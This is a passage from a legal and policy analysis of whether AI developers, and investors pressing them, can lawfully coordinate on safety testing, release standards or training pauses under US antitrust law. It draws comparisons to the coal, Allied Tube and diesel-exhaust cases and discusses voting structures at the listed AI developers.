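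American law is unusually strict about cooperation between competitors on sustainability. Hanawalt and Fitch list the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore among the places where competition authorities have endorsed such cooperation to varying degrees. By contrast, the Justice Department and the FTC argued in the coal case that Section 1 applies fully to coordinated environmental and social restraints, according to Gibson Dunn. Victor Flatt, an environmental law professor quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Victor Flatt examines BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street coal antitrust case* (2025), said the ruling signals that courts may see joint net zero efforts as potentially anticompetitive, though it does not prove wrongdoing.

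## Whether AI developers may agree on safety among themselves

Investors who press several AI developers to adopt the same safety standard may lead those developers to act as if they had agreed on it. The legal risk is greatest if the developers could not lawfully have made that agreement themselves. Competitors can cooperate on safety in many ways, but the more an agreement limits what they develop or sell, the harder it is to defend.

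The five kinds of agreement below are ordered from least to most risky. No court appears to have ruled on any such agreement between AI developers, so the test given for each is a prediction of what a court would apply.

| Agreement | Competition that could be lost | Test a court would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Some of the rivalry to make models safer | Rule of reason |
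| Testing each other's released models | Very little | Rule of reason |
| Access to unreleased models | Uncertainty about a competitor's next product and its timing | Rule of reason, with close attention to what the companies learn |
| A common release standard | Earlier releases, and models that fail the standard | Rule of reason if each developer decides for itself; possibly per se if all promise to wait |
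| An agreed pause in training or release | New models, for as long as the pause lasts | Possibly per se |

### Research and tests of released models

Developers that share methods for making models safe can still compete on price, speed and ability. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) also suggests that they report accidents and near misses to each other and share computing power for safety tests. The main drawback is that a developer has less reason to invest in safety if its competitors get the results for free.

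Antitrust authorities have challenged agreements among carmakers about pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement to share research on these controls to avoid competing to introduce better equipment, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Sharing a safety method is therefore much less risky than agreeing on how much safety to provide.

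In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, tested each other's publicly released models. Any customer can buy access to a released model and test it, so neither company learned much about the other's commercial plans. The antitrust risk would rise if two developers agreed to hide bad results from customers or to delay fixing a flaw their models shared.

### Access to unreleased models

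A developer that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns what the competitor will sell next and roughly when. If it learns that its closest competitor is six months behind, it can delay its own launch. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models, though companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep new products secret. Developers could reduce the legal risk by giving access to an independent tester, which would warn the others about a dangerous flaw without revealing release dates or how capable the model was.

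In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Under the program, called Project Glasswing, the companies could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly.

Madhavi Singh warned in *ProMarket*, a competition policy publication at the University of Chicago, that this alliance could become a front for an illegal cartel. Its members exchange technical data and best practices in private, which might lead them to behave alike in the market. They also get a head start, since Google can secure its browser before smaller competitors secure theirs, and the security firm CrowdStrike can use a tool that other security firms cannot. Singh argues that courts could treat this as a joint refusal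 to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

The concern about information is stronger than the concern about a boycott. A company may generally choose its own customers, so Anthropic did not organise a boycott just by limiting access to its model. The members would have to agree on whom to exclude, and Singh offers no evidence that they did. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has also largely reserved the per se rule for boycotts by groups that have market power or control something competitors need. Early access to Mythos might be something competitors need, but a plaintiff would have to prove it.

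Singh also points out that OpenAI once called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then later released it without the large-scale harms it had warned of. A developer's own claims are therefore a poor basis for deciding how long to restrict a product. Singh proposes that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The review could limit how long members have exclusive access and restrict their discussions to security.

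### A common standard for release

The leading developers could agree on a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon and publish it, leaving each company to decide what to do with its own result. This would resemble the American Petroleum Institute's quality logo for sucker rods, because customers could compare results and a developer could still sell a model that did badly on the test.

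If every developer promises not to release a model until it passes a safety test, they have limited what they sell. They could argue that the promise makes the standard credible and that each can release as soon as its model passes. That argument is reasonable if the test is objective, open to outsiders and run by someone without a commercial interest in the result. It is much weaker if the developers can tighten the test whenever a competitor is about to launch.

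Companies can also use safety standards to keep competitors out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity from antitrust liability. An AI safety test could keep competitors out without anyone rigging a vote. If the test cost $20 million to run, Google could afford it, but the expense would ruin a small start-up.

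### An agreed pause

A developer that stops work alone loses customers to those that continue. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Such a pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, a kind of output limit that the per se rule usually covers.

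He analyses a scheme, proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which the most advanced models are tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. They resume when they have reduced the danger to an agreed level.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause work, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal contract to pause together carries the most risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. A plaintiff could compare the auditor to the Texas cinema manager whose letter led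 the film distributors to adopt the same terms.

Developers cannot easily avoid the antitrust risk of a joint pause by redesigning it. A pause works better if companies make firm promises, notify each other, check compliance and punish anyone who breaks the agreement, but all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed.

An older promise in OpenAI's charter raises the same problem. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but it could hardly assist a competitor without the competitor's consent. Felstead thinks applying the clause could therefore create an unlawful agreement, though the clause's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never apply it.

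Developers would try to persuade a court to use the rule of reason. They could say that judges have no experience of pauses triggered by safety tests, much as Judge Kernodle said of agreements among shareholders. But unlike the asset managers, who don't mine coal, AI developers compete directly with each other, and courts have a great deal of experience with competitors that agree to produce less. A pause could also be profitable, because if all developers stopped, each could save the large expense of training its next model while customers kept paying for existing ones.

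Even under the rule of reason, the developers would face the *Professional Engineers* decision, in which the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that price competition made buildings dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient here because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction. However, antitrust law gives the second reason very little weight. If developers delayed a model because it leaked its customers' data, they could argue that the delay benefited competition by giving buyers a better product. If they delayed it because it could help someone make a weapon, their defence would be weaker despite the more serious danger, because most of the benefit would go to people outside the market.

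Whether developers agree to pause training or to delay a release probably matters less. A delayed release keeps a finished product from people who would buy it today, while a pause in training affects only later models, so the loss from a pause is harder to measure. But AI developers compete largely by improving their models, so a court could treat an agreement to stop improving them as a serious restraint.

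A company's lawyers might reject an agreement that had a fair chance in court because of the possible damages. Suppose 20 million people pay for AI subscriptions, and a six-month pause leaves each with a service worth $2 a month less than it would have been. Their loss is $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million, and any one developer could owe all of it. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government chose not to.

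### The statute on research cooperation

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Its supporters thought the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. The law requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times as much. A defendant can sometimes recover its legal fees, for example if the claim was frivolous.

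A joint laboratory for safety testing could probably qualify, because the law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, and it generally does not protect agreements that limit a member's other research, as a pause in training would. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law to allow temporary limits on output that companies can show are linked to a particular risk.

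The notification process is also a poor fit for urgent work. Engineers who find a flaw that affects a competitor's model may need to warn the competitor that day, before anyone has drafted a contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the process will generally not be available for such informal cooperation. The statute would also do little for a common release standard. Congress extended it to standards bodies in 2004, but the limit on damages protects the organisation, not the participating companies.

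The European Union and Britain exempt many research agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. The largest AI developers together might well exceed that. Both exemptions also generally exclude agreements that limit output.

### Official guidance

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, saying that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Under the old guidelines, the agencies would rarely challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, unless it was illegal per se. Restoring the guidelines would thus do little to protect an agreement among all the leading AI developers.

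In February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance. RAND, a research organisation, and the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that asked them to address AI. According to Just Security, the agencies had issued nothing on AI security risks by August. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Neither new guidelines nor a business review letter for an agreement between leading AI developers appears to have followed.

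The Justice Department's business review letters often take months, although it issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies making and distributing medical supplies. The department can still sue after issuing a letter, and the letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

It is hard to tell how much cooperation the uncertainty prevents. Just Security cites testimony from Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers from someone else's, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. This is fairly direct evidence that antitrust concerns deter cooperation, though it comes from an industry that would like more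 legal protection. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The request concerns technology and governance rather than antitrust relief.

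On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin work on giving the public confidence in AI safety.

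Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They allege that the executives' public exchange was an agreement to slow development and would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has in any case let competitors lobby jointly for laws that restrict competition.

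In one respect the subscribers have a better case than the states do against the asset managers, because the defendants sell competing products and their leaders answered each other in public. But people can endorse a slowdown without promising each other to carry it out. Amodei's request for a waiver suggests that he did not think the companies had already made a deal. The subscribers would also have to show that development slowed because of an agreement, and how that harmed them.

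Later in September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Commitments like these carry little antitrust risk because they do not require anyone to delay a product. The president's support would not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law, though. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along, because Congress had not authorised those officials to grant immunity.

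By November, Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development but proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing and how fast AI may improve itself. Such laws would avoid much of the antitrust problem because, as Felstead notes, companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring with each other. This makes a statute the cleanest solution, though Felstead did not think one was imminent.

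### Proposed exemptions

Some members of Congress want to let AI developers make certain agreements among themselves. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with one representative from each party. The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. It covers six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, serious threats to infrastructure, and humans losing the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system.

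The bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of a model because of these risks. For instance, several developers could agree to give the government access to their models for longer before release than the 30 days an executive order calls for, which are voluntary. They would have to notify the Justice Department first. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. Even then, a court could stop a delay that was likely to make the risk worse.

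Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, write in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely with these safeguards. The exclusive-purpose requirement could also limit how much the bill helps honest companies. A developer ahead of its competitors benefits commercially from a joint delay whether or not it wants to, and might have to persuade a court that the benefit played no part in its decision.

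Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but it does not appear to have become law either. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while also asking for regulations that could keep out new competitors, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

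*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) proposes that states authorize the cooperation instead. Since 1943 the Supreme Court has held that federal antitrust law does not forbid restraints on competition imposed by a state. For private companies to benefit, the state must clearly adopt a policy of replacing competition and must actively supervise what the companies do. If developers wanted to agree on a pause, state officials would have to review the terms and be able to reject them, which would require considerable technical expertise. A state announcement that developers were free to agree would not be enough.

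## How the collusion claims would apply to investors pressing for AI safety standards

Index funds can now own shares in most of the leading AI developers. Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

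OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing when investors valued it at $852 billion. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) describes the timetable that staff heard in August. A month later, Sam Altman said the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

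Investors could therefore run the kind of campaign at AI developers that the states allege investors ran at coal companies. They would start with much less voting power, because founders control most of the listed developers.

### Shares and votes

| Company | Combined stake of the three managers | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | About 15% for BlackRock and Vanguard alone | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 53% |
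| Meta | About 16% | Mark Zuckerberg, with 61% |
| Microsoft | About a fifth | Nobody |
| Amazon | Slightly under a fifth | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | The seven founders, with 50.1%; a trust elects most directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 82% |
| OpenAI | Private | A nonprofit foundation that appoints the board |

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class B shares, which the founders hold, carry ten votes each, Class A shares carry one and Class C shares carry none. Only holders of Class A and Class B shares could vote at the June 2026 meeting, according to the company's notice to shareholders (Alphabet, 2026). According to the data site Simply Wall St, Vanguard owns 7.93% of the company and BlackRock owns 6.69%. But BlackRock has only about 2.5% of the votes, because many of these investors' shares are Class C and the founders'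 shares carry extra votes.

Meta's share structure has a similar effect. Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the equity, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Simply Wall St lists BlackRock's stake as 6.64% and that of one of Vanguard's investment units as 5.6%. State Street's holding was worth $50.6 billion in early 2026 and BlackRock's $96.6 billion, according to the data service HoldingsIntel, which implies that State Street owns about 3.5%. Together these stakes come to about 16% of Meta's shares but 7% of its votes.

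Anthropic went further by giving its founders a single Class F share to hold jointly. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many shares the company issues (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors, so the founders' votes do not decide who controls the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

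The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. The one exception is when most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share. It then follows the split among the Class A votes, so ordinary investors could decide the question.

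Musk holds about 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX, and his Class B shares alone elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). EconoTimes' *State Street's SpaceX Position Includes 19.3 Million Class A Shares* (2026) reports that State Street owned 19.3 million SpaceX Class A shares in November. That equals about 3.5% of the number of shares SpaceX sold when it listed, but a far smaller part of the whole company.

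Investors cannot pressure OpenAI by voting, but they can press Microsoft, which held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation then held about 26% and could appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. New investors have probably reduced both percentages since.

### Developers that own parts of each other

Technology companies, as well as asset managers, are common owners in AI. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), and both sell models that compete with Anthropic's. In late 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion (Nolan 2026), so Microsoft has money in two rival developers as well as models of its own. Google bought shares in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX acquired xAI.

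These stakes resemble Northwest's purchase of Continental shares more than an index fund's holdings. If Google wins customers from Anthropic and costs it $100 million in profit, Google's share of that loss is $13.4 million. This gives Google an incentive to compete less, and because Google sets the price of its own models, the incentive doesn't depend on whether an outside shareholder can influence a manager.

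Neither Amazon nor Google can vote its Anthropic shares, except where the law requires it. That makes it harder for them to influence Anthropic but doesn't change their own incentives. Amazon could also convert loan notes that would raise its stake to 23.6%, slightly more than du Pont had in General Motors. It can convert them only while it owns no more than 12%.

The commercial ties matter at least as much as the shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who buy Claude through cloud marketplaces. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms. Lina Khan, who opened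 an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the FTC, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A year of those payments would equal about four-fifths of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. If competition among AI developers does weaken because of ownership ties, these relationships are a more likely cause than BlackRock's 2.5% of the votes at Alphabet.

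### What investors have asked for

Investors have mostly asked AI companies for reports and better oversight. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social and environmental conduct, organised a coalition of investors to press technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI and explain how they apply them. Each company writes its own principles.

Alphabet's June 2026 ballot had twelve shareholder proposals, according to the governance data firm Boardroom Alpha. Three concerned AI: the board's oversight of it, the misinformation it can generate and the company's use of data. The asset manager Trillium (2026) wrote a proposal about the climate effects of Alphabet's data centers, pointing out that the company's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019.

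Meta's shareholders voted on similar proposals in May. One on oversight of AI data received 10.2% of the votes and one on data protection and chatbots received 6.6%, according to *Meta AGM Results*, published in a corporate governance newsletter. A proposal to end Meta's unequal voting rights received 26.5%.

These results understate support among outside investors. Zuckerberg had about two-thirds of the votes represented at the meeting, based on attendance figures in Meta's filing (Meta, 2026). If he opposed all three proposals, about 30% of the other votes favoured oversight of AI data, about 20% favoured the chatbot proposal and about 80% favoured equal voting rights. At Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI won about 37% of the vote in 2024.

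The clearest case of investors jointly addressing the owner of an AI developer concerned voting rights, not safety. In June 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to SpaceX before it listed (*Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The Council asked for one vote per share or, failing that, for the unequal voting rights to expire. Its policy is that they should expire within seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them.

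The letter also objected to SpaceX's rules on shareholder proposals. An investor would have to hold at least 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders except Musk together hold less than 18%, so nobody could reach 67% without asking for his vote.

None of these efforts involves asking competing developers to adopt a common safety standard for their most capable models, so they carry little antitrust risk. The council's letter concerned how one company governs itself, and the Justice Department and the FTC treat engagement on that subject as ordinary stewardship. A report on misinformation doesn't limit what Google can sell.

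### A hypothetical campaign

Suppose the three managers send a joint letter to Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX. They ask each company to:

- publish a safety policy;
- let outside experts test its models;
- adopt one named safety standard;
- disclose its release plans for the next year;
- stop training models that need more than a set amount of computing power.

In this hypothetical campaign, the managers meet executives at all four companies and announce that they will vote against directors who refuse to adopt the safety standards. Vanguard's settlement with the states would keep it out of most of the campaign until 2031. Felstead's work on AI and antitrust is about agreements among developers, and Judge Kernodle's order is about coal. Applying either to investors in AI is an inference, and a court could disagree.

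### Influence without many votes

In the coal case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas considered the managers more influential because they were generally the largest shareholders. By the same reasoning, a stake gives its holder less influence when one person holds a majority of the votes. The managers could not remove any director at Meta or SpaceX against the wishes of Zuckerberg or Musk. At Anthropic, they have no vote on the directors the trust chooses.

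This would make a Section 7 claim against the managers difficult. Asking companies to stop training might cost them the investment exemption, which covers only investors that are not attempting to reduce competition. But losing the exemption is not itself a violation, and a plaintiff would still have to show that the managers' holdings, or their use of them, were reasonably likely to reduce competition. It is hard to see how 7% of the votes at Meta would do that.

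Index funds also could not easily threaten to withhold money, because they have to buy a company's shares once it joins their index. Active investors have more leverage over developers that need to raise tens of billions of dollars, particularly before a listing. The pension funds wrote to SpaceX at that stage.

Investors could also influence developers without voting. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have all spoken in favour of coordinating to slow AI development. A developer that wants to slow down but fears losing customers needs to know that its competitors will do the same. Investors could provide some of that assurance by sending all the developers a public letter with a deadline and a way of checking compliance. A plaintiff could then cite the executives' statements to argue that the investors had organised a deal the developers already wanted, while the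 developers could cite them to argue that each had its own reasons to slow down and would have done so without the letter.

### Agreement among investors and among developers

In the coal case, the states' biggest problem was showing that the managers had agreed on anything. If investors signed a joint letter, their agreement would be plain. The remaining question would be whether the developers had also agreed with each other. As in the Texas cinema manager's case, much would depend on whether a developer would have accepted the investors' request if it expected the other developers to refuse.

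| Request | Influence and agreement | Restraint and harm | Justification a court could weigh | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Cheap to accept alone, so acceptance says little about an agreement among developers | No limit on sales | Buyers can compare developers | Lawful |
| Accept outside testing | Reasonable to accept alone | Some cost and perhaps a short delay | Buyers learn more about quality | Probably lawful |
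| Adopt one named standard | More attractive if competitors adopt it too | Possibly higher costs for small developers, or blocked releases | Comparable results, if the standard is objective and open | Depends on who writes it and what happens to models that fail |
| Disclose release plans | Costly to accept alone | Less pressure to launch before competitors | Customers can plan ahead | Risky |
| Stop training above a set scale | Makes commercial sense only if others stop | Later and less capable models | Mostly protects people outside the market | Probably unlawful if developers complied together |

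A court might consider the five requests together. If the letter presented them as one plan, a plaintiff could argue that the safety policies and tests existed to enforce the limit on training. Kernodle read the coal managers' pledges, statements and votes together in much the same way.

### Where the coal comparison works and where it fails

The states' case depends on the claim that a coal company can cut its emissions only by mining less. An AI developer, by contrast, can usually reduce risk without reducing output. It can test a model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft or monitor it for misuse, and still sell access to as many customers as it likes, so investors who ask for these measures are not asking it to sell less.

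The comparison fits a pause much better. A limit on the size of training runs restricts what developers can make, and the managers could not say that they had asked only for safety. Developers could still improve their models in other ways, such as by finding more efficient training methods. But a court might see the limit as similar to a promise by manufacturers not to build larger factories, which restricts output even if each company gets more out of its existing factories.

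The managers would be in a weaker position than in the coal case for two reasons. Other mines could replace some of the coal the nine companies stopped producing, but only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and a new competitor would need years to build enough data centers. Coal was also in decline, so its producers had an obvious reason to mine less. If four fast-growing developers stopped training in the month after they received a letter from their largest outside shareholders, another explanation would be much harder to find.

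OpenAI would be in the same position as the private coal mines. The managers hold no voting shares in it, so it could keep training and take customers from the four companies that stopped, which would limit the harm to buyers. A plaintiff could also use OpenAI as a comparison. It needs the same chips and electricity as its competitors, so if it kept releasing models at the usual pace while they slowed down, shortages would be a poor explanation for their delay.

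The managers would also have a weaker financial motive than in the coal case, where the states could point to large profits when prices soared. A pause in AI training would hurt many companies in an index fund's portfolio, including Nvidia and other chipmakers. Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon an average of about $2.3 billion a month under its computing contracts, though it could use the computing power to serve existing customers. A plaintiff who argued that BlackRock sought a pause for profit would have to explain why its other holdings would not lose more. An agreement can be unlawful without a profit motive, but the weaker motive would make it less plausible that the managers had made an agreement.

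### Safety policies and outside testing

If each developer writes its own safety policy, investors have restrained competition very little. The policies give buyers useful information, and each developer can still release whatever it likes. California also passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company that published a policy could cite a reason unrelated to its shareholders.

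In their claim about coal disclosures, the states object to figures that reveal future production. A policy that describes which tests a model must pass would not raise the same objection, because it does not reveal when the next model will be ready or what it will cost. A policy that committed the developer to wait until competitors had passed the same tests would be riskier, because it would contain part of an agreement.

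Outside testing costs money and can delay a release, though a four-week test might not delay anything if the developer ran it alongside its own final checks. A developer often has reasons to accept testing even if competitors don't. Banks and hospitals may prefer a model that someone independent has checked. Under the rule of reason, the managers could argue that the testing benefits competition because it helps buyers judge quality.

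The request becomes riskier if all four companies must use the same tester. The tester would know when each company expected to launch its model and how capable the model was. If it passed this on, the companies could adjust their plans without speaking to each other. The managers would also want to avoid reading the confidential results, since reading them would give the managers more information about the four companies than any one of the companies had.

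### When a standard keeps competitors out

A common standard lets buyers compare models and lets a developer prove once, to every customer's satisfaction, that its models are safe. Both help competition, and courts generally judge standards under the rule of reason. But established companies could harm competition by shaping the standard so that newer companies fail it.

The leading example is *Allied Tube* (1988), a Supreme Court case about steel and plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. Insurers and builders also rely on it, so a product missing from the code is very hard to sell. One of the association's specialist panels had recommended adding plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install, and the members had to approve the addition at their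 annual meeting.

Allied, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, joined other steel companies in filling the meeting with new members. These new members included sales agents, staff from divisions that had nothing to do with electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had kept within the association's rules, but a jury found that they had violated Section 1 and that the plastic company had lost $3.8 million, before tripling.

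The steel companies argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court disagreed because the companies had an economic interest in the outcome and had helped to decide it inside a private association. The Court also said that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Such agreements are acceptable when they are based on the merits of objective expert judgments and the procedure prevents companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

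Asset managers do not make AI models and usually do not belong to the bodies that write technical standards. But in the hypothetical campaign they own large stakes in four established developers and probably little or nothing in the start-ups that might replace them. If the named standard favoured the four developers, the managers would gain from its adoption. A plaintiff would look for evidence that the managers chose the standard for that reason, or that the developers suggested it.

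The antitrust risk would depend heavily on the wording of the request. If the managers named a government framework, such as the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, it would be hard to argue that they had rigged it. If they named one written by the four developers, the case would look much more like *Allied Tube*. The risk would also be higher if a model had to meet the standard before release.

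A standard can also weaken competition among the companies that meet it. Suppose Anthropic would have spent more on safety than the standard requires to attract cautious customers. If all four companies treat the standard as sufficient, Anthropic may spend only enough to meet it. The European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had broken antitrust rules by agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The managers would have a better defence if their letter described the standard as a minimum.

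European law makes similar distinctions. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore it, and those that want to use it can do so on fair terms. An investor threat to vote against directors would make companies less free to ignore the standard, though less so where the threat is empty.

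### Release plans

A request for public release dates has the worst balance of risk and benefit. Public schedules would let every developer see when its competitors plan to launch, and a developer that knows they will not launch soon can delay its own release. Buyers could then wait longer even though no developer has agreed to a delay.

Kernodle allowed the states' claim about coal production plans to continue. A similar claim about AI launch schedules seems stronger in one respect, because a developer's next model is one of its most closely guarded secrets, whereas a coal mine's past output is public and its production rarely changes suddenly. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and can already see some of its prices through their cloud marketplaces, so a public launch schedule would add to what they know.

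The managers could reply that customers would see the same information. A company that builds its products on Claude or Gemini would benefit from knowing when the next version is coming, and developers sometimes announce models in advance for that reason. But when they do so voluntarily, they choose what to reveal and when.

A public schedule would improve safety by giving governments and testers time to prepare. But developers could do the same by sharing the schedule in confidence with a government agency or an independent tester, so the managers would find it hard to explain why it had to be public.

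### Stopping training

The outcome would depend on how the developers responded to the request to stop. If they all ignored it, the managers' agreement would have had no effect on competition, and a claim under the rule of reason would probably fail. If only one developer stopped, buyers could turn to the others.

The antitrust risk is most serious if the campaign works. Kernodle applied the rule of reason to the alleged agreement among the coal investors. But suppose each AI developer told the managers that it would stop if the other three did, and the managers passed on these replies. The developers would then have made an agreement as competitors, with the managers as organisers. A court could apply the per se rule to everyone involved, as an appeals court did to Apple and the book publishers, and would not need proof that prices rose.

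The managers' best defence would be that AI's dangers are far greater than anything in the coal or conduit cases, but they would face the same obstacle as the engineers who argued that price competition made buildings unsafe.

### Measuring the harm

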